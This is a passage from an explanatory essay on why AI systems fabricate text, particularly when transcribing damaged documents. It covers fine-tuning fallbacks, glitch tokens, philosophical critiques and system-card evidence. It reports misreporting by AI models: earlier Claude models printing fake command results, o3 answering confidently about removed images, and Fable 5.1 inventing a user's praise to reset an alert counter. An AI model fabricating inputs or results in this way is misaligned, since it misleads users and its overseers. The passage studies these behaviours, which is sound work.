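The fallback is then the best continuation given the transcription so far but not the page, so it changes with every word.

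Suppose a bank form contains an illegible eight-digit account number. After the words "Account number", digits are almost certain to follow, but each possible digit still has a probability of about 10%. The system picks one at each step until it has printed eight. The result has about one chance in 100 million of being right, but it looks just like a number the system has read correctly. In other places, context determines the content as well as the format. If the last word of "payable on the first day of each month" is illegible, a system can supply "month" from the preceding words alone and will usually be right.

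A developer can see that a digit classifier's probabilities are nearly equal, but users of a text generator normally see only the words, as in the surname example. Extending the view from classifiers to text generators is an inference from how they work, and the experiments by Kang, Setlur and colleagues do not test it directly. The inference fits the tests by Kargaran and colleagues, in which Gujarati pages came out as Devanagari. The letter shapes may have narrowed the choice to a few Indian scripts, of which Devanagari is the most widely used.

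Users found what may be a similar fallback in Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, reports that the prompt "see the below", followed by a dash and nothing else, led the model to reply to material the user never sent. When asked to see a mathematical proof below, it produced a proof. Hruss suggests that the model was behaving like a base model and completing the user's unfinished message. The effect is not consistent, as Pollak reports in *What Claude saw below* that the model's first reply to the same prompt began "Nothing arrived".

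### How fine-tuning sets the fallback

Developers can change what a model falls back on through fine-tuning, a form of post-training in which the model is trained further on a smaller set of examples. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned many copies of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and varied only a small part of the data.

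Kang, Wallace and colleagues start from the fine-tuning questions that the base model cannot answer. The model has no relevant knowledge to draw on for these, but it can still reduce its average loss by learning what kind of answer they usually get. They call the result an intelligent "blind guess". Like the optimal constant solution, it is the output that minimizes average loss, but over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples instead of the whole training set. They predicted that a fine-tuned model would give this blind guess whenever it met an unfamiliar question.

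They tested the prediction on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. They fine-tuned one model on data in which the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters, and another on data in which the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C.

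A second set of experiments used TriviaQA, a collection of short factual questions. Before fine-tuning, the researchers had the base model answer each question twelve times and counted the wrong answers to measure how unfamiliar it was. They then prepared three versions of the data:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
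- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers attached to questions at random, it said "I don't know" about equally often whether a question was familiar or not.

The random version is the important control because it shows that many examples of abstention are not enough to teach a model when to abstain. The examples have to match the gaps in that particular model's knowledge. The result for true answers is more awkward for developers, because it means correct training data can teach a model to make things up. If a person writes down a correct answer that the model has not already learned, training on it teaches the model only to produce something that looks like an answer.

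Rewards change the fallback in the same way. In another experiment, a right answer to a multiple-choice question earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3. With four options, a random guess is worth:

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

When the model also lost 3 points for abstaining, it increasingly guessed at random as questions became less familiar. When it lost nothing for abstaining, it increasingly abstained. This connects the fallback to the view that systems guess because guessing is rewarded. The model learns its fallback from the reward and uses it more as questions become less familiar.

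Reward models, which developers use to grade answers during training, also fall back on their own training when a statement is unfamiliar. If all the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training were true statements, it rated unfamiliar statements as true, whether they were or not. Such a reward model rewards a language model for inventing details about obscure people. Kang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to avoid giving high ratings to unfamiliar statements, and the language models trained with them wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

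All of this evidence comes from one small model released in 2023, tested on questions in the same style as the fine-tuning questions. The results therefore cover unfamiliar facts in a familiar format, and provide little evidence about how a model handles a damaged page or a rare script. If the same principle holds for transcription, a model would learn to supply damaged words if the human transcribers in its training data restored them from context, and to mark gaps if they wrote "illegible".

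### Letters hidden inside tokens

Some information can be hard for a model to get at even before it starts reasoning, because a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens and passes the model a number for each one. The word DEEPSEEK can arrive as D, EEP, SEE and K. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds it contains, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI went as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to a poor model and less to the unusual question.

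Tokens explain only some of these mistakes. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models without a reasoning stage on English words of four to ten letters. The models averaged 77% at counting a given letter, 44% at locating its first occurrence, and 32% at locating its last. For GPT-4o, the best of the seven, the number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with counting errors, but the longer the token that contained the letter, the less often the model located it correctly. A token seems to preserve information about which letters a word contains better than information about their positions.

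Researchers can also test the role of tokens by giving a model text as a picture instead. *See the Text* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small vision-language model, answered 58% of 5,000 letter-counting questions correctly when the text was given as tokens and 64% when it was given as a picture. The improvement would probably be larger if tokens were the main obstacle, although reading from a picture also introduces errors.

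In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that miscount letters still hold the right count internally. They asked versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with two to nine billion parameters how often a letter occurred in a word. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most models scored close to the 33% expected from chance. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the right count from the numbers inside each model. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model's own answer was wrong.

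The information was therefore present but did not reach the output. It was already weaker at the position where the model produces its answer, and the last layers then shifted probability from the right count to a default. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Models trained to follow instructions did little better.

This complicates the fallback view. A simple classifier could read the signal from the model's internal numbers even though the model answered "1" to everything, so a constant answer does not prove that the input was illegible to the system. However, such classifiers, known as probes, can also detect information that a model has no way of using. Datta and colleagues also found no improvement between the smaller and larger models they tested, but GPT-4o's 89% on Uzan and Pinter's counting questions suggests that the weakness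 does not persist at every scale.

### Glitch tokens

A glitch token is one that a model cannot process normally, usually because it almost never appeared in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces the problem to how developers build tokenizers. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together in a sample of text. If that sample differs from the model's training data, a string can get its own token and then almost never appear in training. Fragments of internet usernames are typical cases, and the best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

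The model represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, which training adjusts when the token appears. In models with separate embeddings for input and output, the input embedding of a token that never appears in training stays near its small starting values. It can instead shrink towards zero if training includes weight decay, a standard technique that steadily reduces a network's numbers. The token then gives the rest of the network only a weak signal, much like the faded signals in image classifiers.

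A comparison of three models supports this explanation. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J use the same tokenizer, but GPT-J's training data was less like the text used to build it. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 of 999 suspect tokens in GPT-2 XL and 200 of 999 in GPT-J. In GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same collection, they confirmed only 10 of 993. Across the models they tested, such tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

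Glitch tokens still occur in recent models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. A model that received the name as a single glitch token fluently but wrongly described a game about building forts, an answer that fitted the familiar word "fort". When the researchers added a space, so that the name arrived as ordinary tokens, the model described the icon library.

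In ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, 12% to 20% of tokens failed Tang and colleagues' test. A token failed if the model could not repeat it, spell it or count its characters, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier 0.1% to 1%. For many of the failed tokens, the model could repeat and spell the token but could not count its characters. Tang and colleagues also list Claude Opus 5 among the affected models, but for this they cite the post about "see the below", a prompt made of common words.

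Their repair shows that the encoding caused many of the failures. They replaced each faulty token with ordinary tokens that spell the same string, without changing the model. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens. Average accuracy rose from 45% to 68% on a sample of tasks that involved answering questions about such strings, copying them or completing them in code. The models could already do much of this work when the strings were encoded in ordinary tokens. The remaining errors must have other causes or come from tokens that the repair did not fix.

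### Detail lost to low resolution

Images can lose detail even earlier, when software shrinks them to the size that the encoder accepts. An A4 page shrunk to 896 pixels high, the size that Gemma 3 uses, has about three pixels per millimetre. A lower-case "e" in ten-point type is then about five pixels high, and the bar that distinguishes it from a "c" is less than one pixel thick. Systems that accept larger images or cut a page into tiles keep more of the detail.

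Reasoning helps much less with shrunken page images than it does with tokens. The token "EEP" always stands for the same three letters, so a model can learn its spelling in training and write it out when a question requires it. If shrinking the page has erased the difference between two words, reasoning about the image codes can't restore it. The system would need a sharper image or a clue elsewhere in the document.

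## The view that these systems never deal in truth or meaning

Some critics argue that a language model produces false sentences in the same way as true ones, so fabrication is normal operation and accuracy is a by-product. They reject the assumption, shared by explanations based on rewards or learned fallbacks, that fabrication is a fault with a cause. The Bachelor's *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), an opinion piece in a student newspaper, raises this objection to the work of Kalai and colleagues. It argues that the word "hallucinate" wrongly suggests a process of perceiving or thinking that occasionally malfunctions.

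The surname example shows why this view is attractive. The system ran the same calculation on the clean, blurred and blank forms, and no step in that calculation separates reading from inventing.

### Indifference to truth

The best-known version of this view comes from Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow. Their article *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) takes the term "bullshit" from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In Frankfurt's account, a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, such as a student who hasn't done the reading and writes whatever sounds knowledgeable. A Language Log post about the article, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, quotes Frankfurt's remark that bullshit "need not be false", so the student's answer is still bullshit if it happens to be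 right.

Frankfurt also thought that bullshitters try to deceive people about what they are doing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater treat this deception as optional. *Output first*, Wyatt's slides for a talk, summarises the distinction they draw between soft and hard bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to the truth, while hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. The three philosophers are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit and suggest more tentatively that it also produces hard bullshit.

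"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, and its developers designed it to write text that looks human-written. True sentences are often more likely continuations than false ones, so the output will be right more often than chance, but so will a skilled human bluffer. One objection is that a rock doesn't care about truth either, and nobody calls a rock a bullshitter. The paper's reply is that a rock doesn't produce sentences that look like statements of fact and wasn't designed to be convincing.

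They think the word "hallucination" suggests the wrong remedy, because it implies that the system misperceives the world and that better input would fix the problem. They argue that a model connected to a database uses the retrieved text to make its reply more convincing, and that it writes its database queries by the same kind of prediction it uses to write replies. Their examples date from 2023 and are weak evidence about current systems. But the general point also applies to documents, since a sharper scan makes the right surname more probable without changing how the model produces it.

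*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies Frankfurt's idea to the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. It argues that the ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which measures truth, and calls the result "structural indifference". This is too strong a description of training in general, because raters can mark down errors they notice and some training rewards only right answers.

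In *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024) use statistical analysis of text to argue that chatbots play a "language game of bullshit". However, word statistics can only show that chatbot text resembles bullshit in style, and people can write true statements in that style too.

### Form without meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or the pixels in an image of text. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a person can use the expression to convey. On their account, understanding means recovering i from e. Intents are about things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open,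 so the system's training data contains expressions but not the intents paired with them.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by undersea telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

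The octopus can manage small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is. It may have noticed that "coconut" appears in the same sort of sentence as "mango", and that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A accepts the reply only because A reads meaning into it. When a bear attacks, A asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it would have to connect words with real objects. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

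The octopus's reply about the catapult resembles what AI systems do with unfamiliar documents. The octopus matches an unfamiliar message to familiar ones and sends the usual answer, and the person who receives it notices nothing odd.

Bender and Koller add that more text would not help, because people constantly have new things to say about a changing world. They also reject the comparison with children, who learn language by interacting with other people. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it.

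Today's chatbots would give A usable advice about the bear, but that does not refute the argument, which covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from dialogues that record whether people understood each other. They also argue that a model trained only on Java programs would not learn what the programs do when they run, but accept that many collections of code include tests that list inputs with expected outputs, which provide a partial link to meaning. Current models learn from captioned images, human ratings and automatically checked answers, so the original argument does not cover most of them.

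Transcription poses a different problem for this view. By Bender and Koller's definition, a page image and its transcription are both form, so copying one into the other requires no grasp of meaning. A system with no access to meaning could therefore copy text accurately. Tesseract, an OCR program, never corrected the scrambled words in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Lack of access to meaning may explain why a system doesn't notice that a sentence it invented is absurd, but not why it invented the sentence.

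### Errors as a system's ordinary logic

Louise Amoore, a political geographer, reaches a related conclusion in *Cloud Ethics* (2020) without relying on a theory of meaning. Amoore argues that when an algorithm does something that looks mad, it reveals how the algorithm always works, though people tend to treat it as a lapse and ask for somebody to make the algorithm rational again. The algorithm assigns weights to features of its input, applies thresholds, and reduces many possible outcomes to a single output. From this perspective, the Devanagari that models printed for Gujarati pages shows which differences between the scripts had little weight in the calculation.

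The political scientist James Scott describes what such a calculation leaves out. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is about legibility, his term for simplifying people, land and nature into categories that officials can count and control. In the eighteenth century, German foresters began to record a forest as a volume of saleable timber. Their tables left out the plants that villagers used as food, fodder and medicine. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take surnames from a catalogue, so that officials could keep track of taxpayers. Both schemes simplified or dropped whatever did not fit their categories.

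Scott's usage places the fault in the scheme rather than the input. A village's naming customs are clear to the villagers but illegible to a tax office that has no column for them. Likewise, a crisp page of Thaana that a system renders as Arabic is illegible only to that system. This is an analogy, since Scott was writing about states, and neither book predicts how often a system will make such errors. Schemes can also change, because developers can extend a system's coverage by adding training data, as Qwen3-VL's developers did. At least some of what a system leaves out therefore depends on what data its developers collected.

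### The proof that every model hallucinates

A mathematical argument appears to give this view its strongest support. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a procedure that a program can carry out and that always produces an answer. It represents the truth as another function, f, which assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

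Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It has four steps:

1. Take a family of models that a program can list one after another, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. One such family contains every current language model.
2. List every possible question.
3. Make a table of each model's answer to each question.
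4. Define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on.

Here is the corner of such a table, for questions with yes-or-no answers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
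| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Each correct answer reverses the bold entry above it, so every model gets at least one question wrong. The correct answers are computable, since a program can find the answer to question 3, for example, by running model 3 and reversing its output.

Each model makes infinitely many errors if the correct answer to each question is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Model 3, for example, is then wrong on question 3 and on every later question. This requires answers of more than one word, so that there is always another string to choose.

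Xu and colleagues then apply the result to a list that contains one model at all its stages of training. So for every computable model, there is some computable truth on which it errs infinitely often. More training data and more parameters do not change this, because the result is still a computable model. A model also cannot remove all its errors by checking its own answers.

Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples, since a reader may object that nobody cares about a truth designed to contradict a list of models. One example is the task of listing every string of a given length made from two characters. There are about a million such strings of length 20 and about a quadrillion of length 50, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than the list must fail once the strings are long enough.

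Mohsin and colleagues add that a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many cases of the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish running. If the model were wrong about only finitely many, a program could look up the correct answers for those in a table, use the model for all the others, and so solve the halting problem completely. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

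### Two meanings of "inevitable"

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can look up in a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, or work out with a calculator, such as 3 + 8. It answers "I don't know" to everything else.

Both results can stand because they make different claims:

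- Xu and colleagues show that for every model there is some possible truth on which it errs.
- Kalai and colleagues show that for the actual truth about a fixed list of questions, there is a model that never errs.

For any printed phone book, one can imagine a town in which some of the numbers would be wrong, but that doesn't mean the phone book for a real town contains a mistake. Similarly, the calculator correctly gives 11 for 3 + 8, and the proof only describes an imaginary case in which a different answer would be correct.

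The two sides also treat "I don't know" differently. In Xu and colleagues' formal definition, any output other than the one correct answer is a hallucination, so the fixed-list system hallucinates whenever it declines a question that has an answer. Their discussion is less strict, which makes the disagreement narrower than the two slogans suggest. They grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and say their conclusion concerns useful models, which eventually answer something outside their training data. They also say the theorem does not apply to a model that receives outside information about the truth, for example from a database.

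Kalai and colleagues use "inevitable" in a statistical sense that applies to well-calibrated base models. Their bound doesn't apply to the fixed-list system because that system predicts ordinary text very poorly. Making it reliable means giving up nearly all the range that makes language models useful.

Even infinitely many errors can be rare in practice, a position Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) state in their title, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. For example, suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter one only about once in a million questions.

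The theorem has little bearing on damaged documents because it assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. That assumption fails if "Clark" and "Clerk" blur into the same image. The resulting errors come from missing information, not diagonalisation.

### Replies to the charge of indifference

Wyatt sets out three objections that the philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan raised in 2025. First, developers tune some models for correct answers, and these models appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Second, comparing models to human bullshitters treats them too much like people. A human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, while it is doubtful that a model can care about anything. Third, the thesis condemns every output equally. Wyatt contrasts a ChatGPT list of five nonexistent articles with a Claude report that found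 real flaws in a draft paper, both of which are bullshit by Hicks, Humphries and Slater's definition.

The first objection is the most serious, and the three philosophers' own reasoning strengthens it. When they argue for hard bullshit, they suggest that ChatGPT may have something like intentions because its training resembles artificial selection, which can give a thing a function. But if selecting for human-sounding text gives a model the function of sounding human, then selecting for right answers should give it the function of being right. That function would cover only the kinds of answers checked in training, so a model rewarded for correct mathematics might still lack the function of getting the date on a letter right.

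The fact that a model predicts one word after another also does not settle whether it deals in truth or meaning. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce one word at a time, and that the statistical analysis in their paper does not depend on next-word prediction.

The view that models are indifferent to truth is also hard to reconcile with evidence that their internal states carry signals about whether their answers are accurate. GPT-4o tended to abstain when its confidence was low, which suggests that such signals can affect what a model does. But in the letter-counting tests by Datta and colleagues, the right count was detectable inside the models while they gave a default answer, which is close to what we would expect if they were indifferent.

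Routledge (2025) argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that the thesis has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. The paper also presents evidence that talk of bullshit is counterproductive in education, where it can undermine efforts to reduce the harm from these tools.

Wyatt instead judges the output and ignores the process. On Wyatt's account, a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. This test separates the invented articles from the useful report, but it works less well for transcription. A system that prints "Clark" for every blank form will often be right by luck, and each lucky guess helps someone who only wants to know the person's name. An archivist who wants to know what is on the page would still object, because the system never read a name there. Hicks, Humphries and Slater's focus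 on process accounts for this objection, even if "bullshit" is the wrong word.

Whether these systems deal in meaning also depends on how meaning is defined. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) offers an account in which truth and reference belong to the practice of using language and do not require a link to objects outside it. On this account, a model that states that something is true expresses a commitment within the conversation. This would allow text-only models to have a kind of meaning, but it would not ensure that their commitments match a document.

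### Evidence that would count against the view

No evidence could disprove some versions of this view. If being indifferent to truth only means not caring about it, and machines cannot care about anything, then every machine is indifferent, however accurate it becomes. Because this description applies equally to every machine, it cannot be used to predict which pages a system will misread or whether one system will fabricate more than another.

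A testable version of this view would claim that whether a model outputs a statement does not depend on how likely the statement is to be true, judging by the model's internal states. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) takes a step toward testing this with a "Bullshit Index" that measures a model's indifference to truth. Because the index measures indifference by degree, it allows for the possibility that indifference could fall. A model that asserted what its internal states support and otherwise abstained would be evidence against the claim, especially if researchers could change its answers by altering those states.

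Some evidence of this kind already exists from logic puzzles. The small model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a one-point penalty abstained far more often on harder puzzles than on easier ones. If its abstentions had been unrelated to its chance of being right, it would have abstained about equally often on both. A similar test on documents would compare how often a system abstains on readable and unreadable passages.

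Some philosophers prefer a narrower definition, in which a machine bullshits when it answers a factual question without first checking whether the answer is true. By that definition, a system that compared each transcribed line with the image before releasing it would not be bullshitting. The charge would apply to particular designs, and developers could answer it by adding a check that works.

Bender and Koller name a possible counterexample to their own argument. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They add that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Success at a task therefore cannot refute their claim about meaning unless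 both sides agree beforehand that the task requires understanding.

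## The view that these systems are rational readers and becoming more robust

Defenders of these systems judge them by how well they use the evidence they have, without asking whether they understand it. The best guess at a damaged word uses both the marks on the page and the words that usually appear in that position. A system that reads this way will sometimes print the wrong word, as will any reader who has to choose one. Defenders argue that many misreadings come from a method that corrects more errors than it causes, and that newer systems make them less often.

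### When context helps

Take 100 blurred forms, 80 from people called Clark and 20 from people called Clerk. On each form, the marks favour the right name with a probability of 60% and the wrong one with a probability of 40%, which matches the evidence of 1.5 to 1 in the earlier example. One system goes by the marks alone. Another also takes into account that Clark is four times as common. Since 4 to 1 outweighs 1.5 to 1, it always prints "Clark". On average, the two systems would do as follows:

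| System | Clarks read correctly, of 80 | Clerks read correctly, of 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks alone | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Marks and context | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Context helps the system read 32 Clarks correctly that it would otherwise misread, but makes it misread 12 Clerks. Always picking the most probable name still minimises the expected number of errors.

The benefit depends on the prior fitting the documents. In a town where half the forms come from people called Clerk, the second system would print "Clark" every time and get 50 forms right, ten fewer than the system that ignores context. The two systems would do equally well if 40% of the forms came from Clerks. This is a weak point in the defence, because the system's prior may be wrong for unfamiliar documents in particular.

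### Ciphers and archives

A surname on a form comes with little context. A long text comes with much more, and ciphers show how far that can take a reader. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another, so there are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much text a solver needs before only one key is likely to produce sensible words. For English, the calculation is:

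letters needed ≈ log₂(26!) / 3.2 ≈ 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28

The top number measures the uncertainty about the key in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. The 3.2 is roughly how many bits of that uncertainty the patterns of English remove with each letter. Without a prior that includes these patterns, a solver could not tell the right key from a wrong one, however long the text.

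In 2026, people using general-purpose AI models began to solve historical ciphers that had resisted specialists for centuries. One was an 1809 military briefing to Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. Carter Church, an engineer at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a single blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the model transcribed the marks and broke the code, jobs normally done by different specialists. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) that people had used AI to crack most of his list since mid-September.

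The Marmont letter is good evidence that these systems are rational readers and becoming more robust, because the scan was poor and the content unfamiliar. Until the code was partly deciphered, the model could not use ordinary words to identify blurred marks.

Historians are also using AI on fragile documents and on archives too large for people to read. The Straits Times (2026), in an AI-generated summary of the AFP report, lists the Herculaneum scrolls, 10 million Hebrew pages and 14,600 Latin pages from Notre Dame. These numbers indicate how much material AI can make accessible, but not how accurately it reads each page.

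Ciphers suit AI models partly because a solver can check a proposed solution. A wrong key usually produces gibberish, so the model can discard it and try another. The security researcher Bruce Schneier writes in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) that AI is good at tasks that involve a lot of "searching and testing". He was discussing a 370-year-old cipher that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reportedly solved in 44 minutes. That solution is disputed, and a reader of his blog linked to a purported refutation. The cipher is only two lines long, so it has much less text to test a key against than a letter would.

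The details that matter most in a damaged document often can't be tested this way. If a system prints "Clark" for "Clerk", or gets one digit of an account number or the day in a date wrong, the rest of the form still makes sense. Success with ciphers is therefore better evidence that a system can read long, connected passages than that it can read isolated names and figures.

### How people fill gaps

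People also read partly by expectation. In 2006 the psychologist Keith Rayner and colleagues had students read sentences in which some words had their letters in the wrong order. The students understood the sentences well, but read about 11% more slowly when the scrambled letters were inside the words and about 36% more slowly when the first letters were affected. A person reading for meaning turns "prbolem" into "problem", much as olmOCR-2 did in the tests by Lee and colleagues. But the slower reading suggests that people register the difficulty, while a finished transcription usually shows no sign of it.

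Speech offers a closer parallel to fabrication. In 1970 the psychologist Richard Warren recorded a sentence and replaced one sound in the word "legislatures" with a cough. Of 20 listeners, 19 said that no speech sound was missing, and the other named the wrong sound as missing. They believed they had heard a sound that was not in the recording, but this error gave them the right word.

When the recording contained a short silence instead of a cough, listeners noticed the gap and could locate it. That inference makes sense because a cough could have covered a sound that the speaker made, while silence suggests that the sound was not there. By the same reasoning, a rational reader may restore a word under an ink blot but should leave an empty field empty. The comparison with people therefore helps to excuse a system that guesses at a stained word, but not one that prints a surname for a blank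 form.

### Missing images, files and tools

The best evidence that systems are getting better at recognising missing inputs comes from tests in which developers deliberately remove them. When OpenAI deleted the images from a set of questions about scientific charts, its model o3 reportedly still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time. The reported figure for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI lists as o3's successor, was 9%. Ordinary image benchmarks would not reveal this change, because a high score does not prove that a model processed the image, as The Decoder reports of a study of mirages.

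Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company offered only to selected partners in April, describes similar tests with two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for doing so. In the other, the user might mention an attachment that is not there, leave a placeholder unfilled in a template, or refer to an earlier conversation that never happened. An honest model should point out what is missing.

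Earlier Claude models often wrote a fake command followed by fake results, as if a program had really run. Mythos Preview consistently said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command that the user could run. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to the system card, gives the rates from Anthropic's charts:

- With tools missing, Mythos Preview avoided hallucination on 84.8% of prompts, compared with 61.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 35.1% for Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Opus 4.6.
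- With context missing, it did so on 93.8%, compared with 80.8% for Sonnet 4.6, the best of the earlier models.

The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 exaggerates the progress, because Anthropic chose prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate. The comparison with Haiku 4.5 is fairer and still shows a large improvement. Restraint did not simply rise with capability, since Haiku, the smallest model in the range, did much better than both versions of Opus when tools were missing.

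Later tests covered unfamiliar and faulty inputs as well as absent ones. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, released in July, researchers asked the model to use a command-line tool it had not seen in training. A simulated colleague supplied an example command that would not have worked. The careful response was to read the tool's documentation before running anything that could change the system, and Opus 5 came close to the maximum score. In another test, researchers hid flaws in datasets, such as missing values, or in the code that processed them, such as a rule that turned broken measurements into zeros. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 flagged the problem every time.

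These two results support the claim of growing robustness more directly than ciphers do. When the model met something unfamiliar or damaged, it checked the documentation or warned the user instead of continuing as if nothing were wrong. But in both tests it had documentation to read or data to inspect, and it would have neither if the only evidence were a blurred patch of a page.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports a further improvement in September. Anthropic ran about 4,100 audit sessions for each model, in which one AI model invented situations and played the user, and another graded the transcripts. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than previous models did. The graders counted misrepresenting files, tool outputs or the user's earlier statements as input hallucination. The scores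 can be used to rank models but not to estimate the error rate in ordinary use, because the graders applied every measure to every session, including those that gave the model little opportunity to misrepresent an input.

AI systems still sometimes fabricate information. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model was supposed to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. The model reported that a user, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. A person who saw only the counter would have had no reason to suspect the fabrication. Anthropic saw erratic behaviour of this general kind in less than 0.001% of the model's responses.

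### Knowledge and restraint

A model can get better at noticing that a file is missing without getting better at noticing that it doesn't know a fact. In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treats a wrong date or an invented citation as a problem of knowledge and calibration, but replying as if a missing attachment were there as a problem of self-awareness.

Recent models have not improved equally at representing their inputs accurately and at abstaining when uncertain. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented its inputs less than earlier models did, but it abstained from factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Opus 5's accuracy on factual questions was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, and its hallucination rate was 6% higher. Mythos 5's scores rose mainly because it answered more questions correctly, whereas Opus 4.8's had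 risen mainly because it abstained when uncertain. Opus 4.8 still gave the fewest wrong answers on three of the four tests of factual knowledge that Anthropic used in June.

The same contrast appears between companies on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misunderstand. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

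hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes right answers, so a rate of 70% means that when the model failed to give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 70% of the time. It does not mean that 70% of all the model's answers are false. The share of all questions that the model answered wrongly is the rate multiplied by the share that it did not get right. The first two columns of the table give figures reported in November 2026, and the others are calculated from them.

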